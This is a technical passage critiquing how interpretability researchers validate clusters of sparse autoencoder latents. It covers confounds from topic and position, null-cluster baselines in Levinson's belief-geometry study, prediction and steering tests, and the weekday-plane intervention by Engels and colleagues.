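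Li and colleagues' clusters are also very broad. With two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third mostly split the English group into short messages and dialogue versus scientific papers. A cluster of five latents could be completely wrong without noticeably affecting agreement between groups of thousands. Shuffling the labels rules out only the possibility that the two groupings are unrelated.

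To test a single cluster, a researcher could average φ over its pairs and compare the result with the average for random pairs of similar activation frequency. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison in an appendix to an earlier version of the study. They found that latents had higher φ with their nearest neighbours by cosine similarity than with random latents, though the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12. Blocks suit this test better than single tokens because related latents may appear in the same passage without being active on the same token. For example, weekday latents are rarely active on the same token, but a passage that mentions Monday often mentions Tuesday too.

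However, a shared topic or position can make latents co-activate and also give them similar decoder vectors. For example, latents for contracts and for judges are active in the same legal documents, and both decoder vectors may include a direction for legal text. Clustering by cosine similarity and clustering by co-activation would then both group these latents together, even though contracts and judges are not values of one variable.

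Position can have the same effect. Suppose two unrelated latents are each active in 40% of the first blocks of documents but in only 5% of the three later blocks, and are independent within each block. Across all blocks, φ is 0.19. If both decoder vectors also contain a direction for "near the start of the document", that raises their cosine similarity too. Computing φ separately for each block position would give zero in this example. Computing it separately for each document type can similarly reduce the influence of topic. Bhalla and colleagues warn that raw co-activation doesn't separate latents for one variable from latents for concepts that merely appear together, so they use Ising couplings instead.

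### Clusters compared with random groups

Matthew Levinson used null clusters in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, where he looked for clusters that represent a probability distribution over a few hidden states of the text. With three states, each distribution is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The point's barycentric coordinates are the weights of the three corners, which add up to 1. With four states, the shape is a tetrahedron. The general term for these shapes is a simplex.

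Levinson first tested his method on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. Five independent processes jointly generated each token, so he knew which hidden states the model had to track. He clustered the decoder vectors of an SAE with 256 latents into six groups. Each process had its own best-matching cluster, and the sixth cluster was noise. On new data, those five clusters explained 31% to 89% of the variance in their processes' hidden states, averaging 61%.

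This shows that k-subspace clustering can recover known components even when their signals share directions. But the figures are for the best of many settings, and in a real model nobody would know which setting was best. They also measure only how well a cluster predicts its own process, so a cluster could still score highly with a small false merge, such as a few latents for another process.

Levinson clustered the 16,384 latents of a layer-20 SAE for Gemma 2 9B twice, once into 512 groups and once into 768. He fitted simplexes to the reconstructed activations and selected 13 clusters with 4 to 26 latents each. He then divided the same latents at random into sets with the same distribution of sizes and applied the same selection criteria. Three random sets passed and became the null clusters.

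If clusters and random sets were equally likely to pass, at least 13 of the 16 passes would come from clusters only about 1% of the time. Clustering therefore seems to find more structure than random selection. But three random sets also passed, so perhaps three of the 13 selected clusters are no better than chance.

Random groups can also look meaningful in later tests. Levinson used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the model's next-token predictions between and within the corners of each simplex. A ratio above 1 means predictions differ more between corners than within them. All 13 selected clusters had a ratio above 1, but so did all three null clusters, and eight of the selected clusters scored lower than every null cluster. Levinson therefore treats this comparison as a sanity check, not as evidence for his hypothesis.

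### Predicting the next token

Levinson's main test checks whether a cluster's barycentric coordinates predict the model's output better than any single latent does. He chose the 50 next tokens whose probabilities varied most and fitted linear models to predict each token's log-probability. One model used the coordinates, and the others each used the activation of one latent. He compared the coordinates with the best single latent on samples near the simplex's corners and again on samples from its interior.

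Five of the 13 selected clusters passed on at least one set of samples. The table gives the share of the 50 tokens that the coordinates predicted better, with the null clusters for comparison.

| Cluster | Latents | Near corners | Interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
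| 512_138 (null) | 51 | 0% | 0% |
| 512_345 (null) | 47 | 6% | 0% |
| 768_310 (null) | 17 | 22% | 0% |

According to the caption of the study's results table, one null cluster passed on interior samples, but according to the text, none passed on either set. The caption is probably a mistake, because all three null clusters in the table have a share of 0 and a p-value of 1 on interior samples.

Five clusters passed the test and none of the three null clusters did. Levinson calls this result central to the study, but it is weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. Several of the five clusters have p-values below $10^{-14}$, but these treat the 50 tokens as independent when the predictions for all of them come from the same text samples. If we count clusters instead, and assume that five of the 16 pass regardless of type, all three null clusters would fail about 29% of the time.

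A false merge could also pass this test. If two unrelated latents each affect the next token, coordinates that combine them will predict it better than either latent alone. Levinson raises this possibility for cluster 512_181, which has the strongest result on both sets of samples. A small language model labeled the cluster's 26 latents, and its labels include social privilege, research methods, error messages, legal principles and maps. At one corner, the privilege latent accounts for 73% of the cluster's activation and the research latent for 19%. The labels may be wrong, but they make the cluster look like a false merge.

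A fairer comparison would use the same number of predictors on both sides. A triangle has two free coordinates, so the natural comparison is with the best pair of latents. Running the test on a deliberate merge of two clusters known to be unrelated would also help. If that merge passes, the test can't distinguish false merges from real variables.

Failing the test isn't evidence of a false merge either. Levinson wants to exclude what he calls tiling artifacts, where latents cover different regions of a shared variable and the best single latent predicts as well as the coordinates do. Latents that tile one variable belong together, so their cluster is correct even though it fails the test.

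### Stricter null clusters

A random group is a weak baseline because its members usually have nothing in common. Suppose a cluster contains unrelated latents that share a position direction. The cluster will differ from random groups on any test that position affects, and a researcher could mistake this difference for evidence of a real variable.

Null clusters matched on position would have the same advantage. For each member of the cluster, the researcher would use the confound measurements already described to find a latent elsewhere in the dictionary that correlates similarly with position. If the matched groups pass the test as often as the cluster does, position is enough to explain the cluster's result. The same procedure works for token frequency.

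Matching on several properties at once is practical. Dividing the dictionary into tenths by each of activation frequency, position correlation and average token frequency gives 1,000 combinations. If the three properties are unrelated, a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 16 candidates for each cluster member. Null clusters should also match the selected clusters in size. Two of Levinson's three null clusters are larger than any of his selected clusters, so size could explain some of the differences between the two types.

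More null clusters are also needed. If none of three passes a test, the true pass rate for null clusters could still be as high as 63% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If the real cluster scores higher than all of 99 null clusters, the p-value is 0.01.

Matching has a drawback when the suspected confound is the variable the latents represent. A correct cluster of character counters would look much like a null cluster matched on position, because its latents represent position. A researcher then needs to check whether the latents' activations change with the counter when the text stays the same.

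### Intervening on a clustered subspace

An intervention can show that the model uses a subspace, which none of the statistical tests can establish. In the Mistral 7B experiment, Engels and colleagues took the plane of the weekday cluster's second and third principal components. Using activations from 49 prompts about weekday arithmetic, they fitted a linear map $P$ from the residual stream, through this plane, to seven points on a circle. To change the weekday to $\alpha'$, they replaced the model's state with approximately

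$$x^*=\bar{x}+P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')-P\bar{x}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average state over the prompts, and $P^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $P$, maps a point on the circle back to a residual-stream vector.

Each of the 49 prompts had six alternative weekdays, which gave 294 interventions. The difference between the scores of the original and new answers averaged −2.01, which is 78% of the −2.58 for a probe trained directly on the model's activations. A plane without weekday information should give an average near zero, because every pair of weekdays occurs in both orders and the differences cancel.

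A successful intervention is much better evidence than a high irreducibility score, but it tests the plane, not which latents belong in the cluster. A city latent wrongly merged into the cluster might be inactive on weekday prompts, and it could tilt the plane slightly without preventing the intervention from working. Fitting the map also requires weekday labels, so the method can't test a cluster until someone has guessed what it represents.

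A test for false merges would also check what else changes. After moving the state from Monday to Thursday, a researcher could ask the model about cities mentioned in the same prompt. The part of the state outside the plane has to stay unchanged, because replacing it with an average erases most other information. If the answers about cities change more than they do after an equally large change in an unrelated plane, the weekday plane probably contains information about cities.

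Levinson's steering experiment shows why interventions need null clusters too. He added a vector pointing towards one corner of a simplex to the model's residual stream, let the model continue the text, and had a second language model judge whether the continuation matched a description of that corner. Eight of the 13 selected clusters qualified because the judge could recognise their descriptions well enough in ordinary text. These eight scored between 0.118 and 0.419, and the three null clusters scored 0.150, 0.272 and 0.358, all within that range.

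Only one selected cluster, 768_596, scored higher than every null cluster. Even if the two types of cluster didn't differ, a selected cluster would have the highest of the 11 scores 73% of the time. The overlap is to be expected, because the latents in a random group are active on particular kinds of text, and pushing the model towards one of those kinds can produce a continuation that matches the group's description.

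Cluster 768_596 also passed the prediction test near the corners, and Levinson considers this combination his best functional evidence. He interprets the corners as third, first and second person, but at each corner a single latent supplies at least 97% of the activation. The automatic labels for these three latents are code-related terms, charitable donations and conversational expressions. They could be unrelated latents for different kinds of text. Steering from one corner to another would then work without any common variable. The judge failed to recognise the second-person corner even in text that Levinson hadn't steered.

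A more coherent description wouldn't show whether a merge is false, because latents that share a theme, like the disaster latents in *Llama Scope*, may not represent the same variable.

An appendix by Engels and colleagues contains a definition that could lead to a more direct test. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ project the model's state $x$ onto two perpendicular parts of a subspace, let $M$ be the rest of the model, and let $h$ extract the answer from its output scores. The subspace is reducible if

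$$h\big(M(P_1x)+M(P_2x)\big)=h\big(M(P_1x+P_2x)\big)$$

for every prompt in the task. In other words, running the model on each part separately and adding the output scores gives the same answer as running it on both parts together. The definition also requires each part to work as a target for interventions on its own. By this standard, unlike the statistical one, latitude and longitude could count as one feature if the model uses them together.

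Engels and colleagues didn't make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, so it can't be used to search for unknown features. That matters less when checking a cluster someone has already found and labelled. A bigger difficulty is that transformer layers are nonlinear, so the separate outputs won't add up exactly to the combined output even when the parts are unrelated. Running the comparison on pairs of clusters known to be unrelated would show how large a difference to expect.
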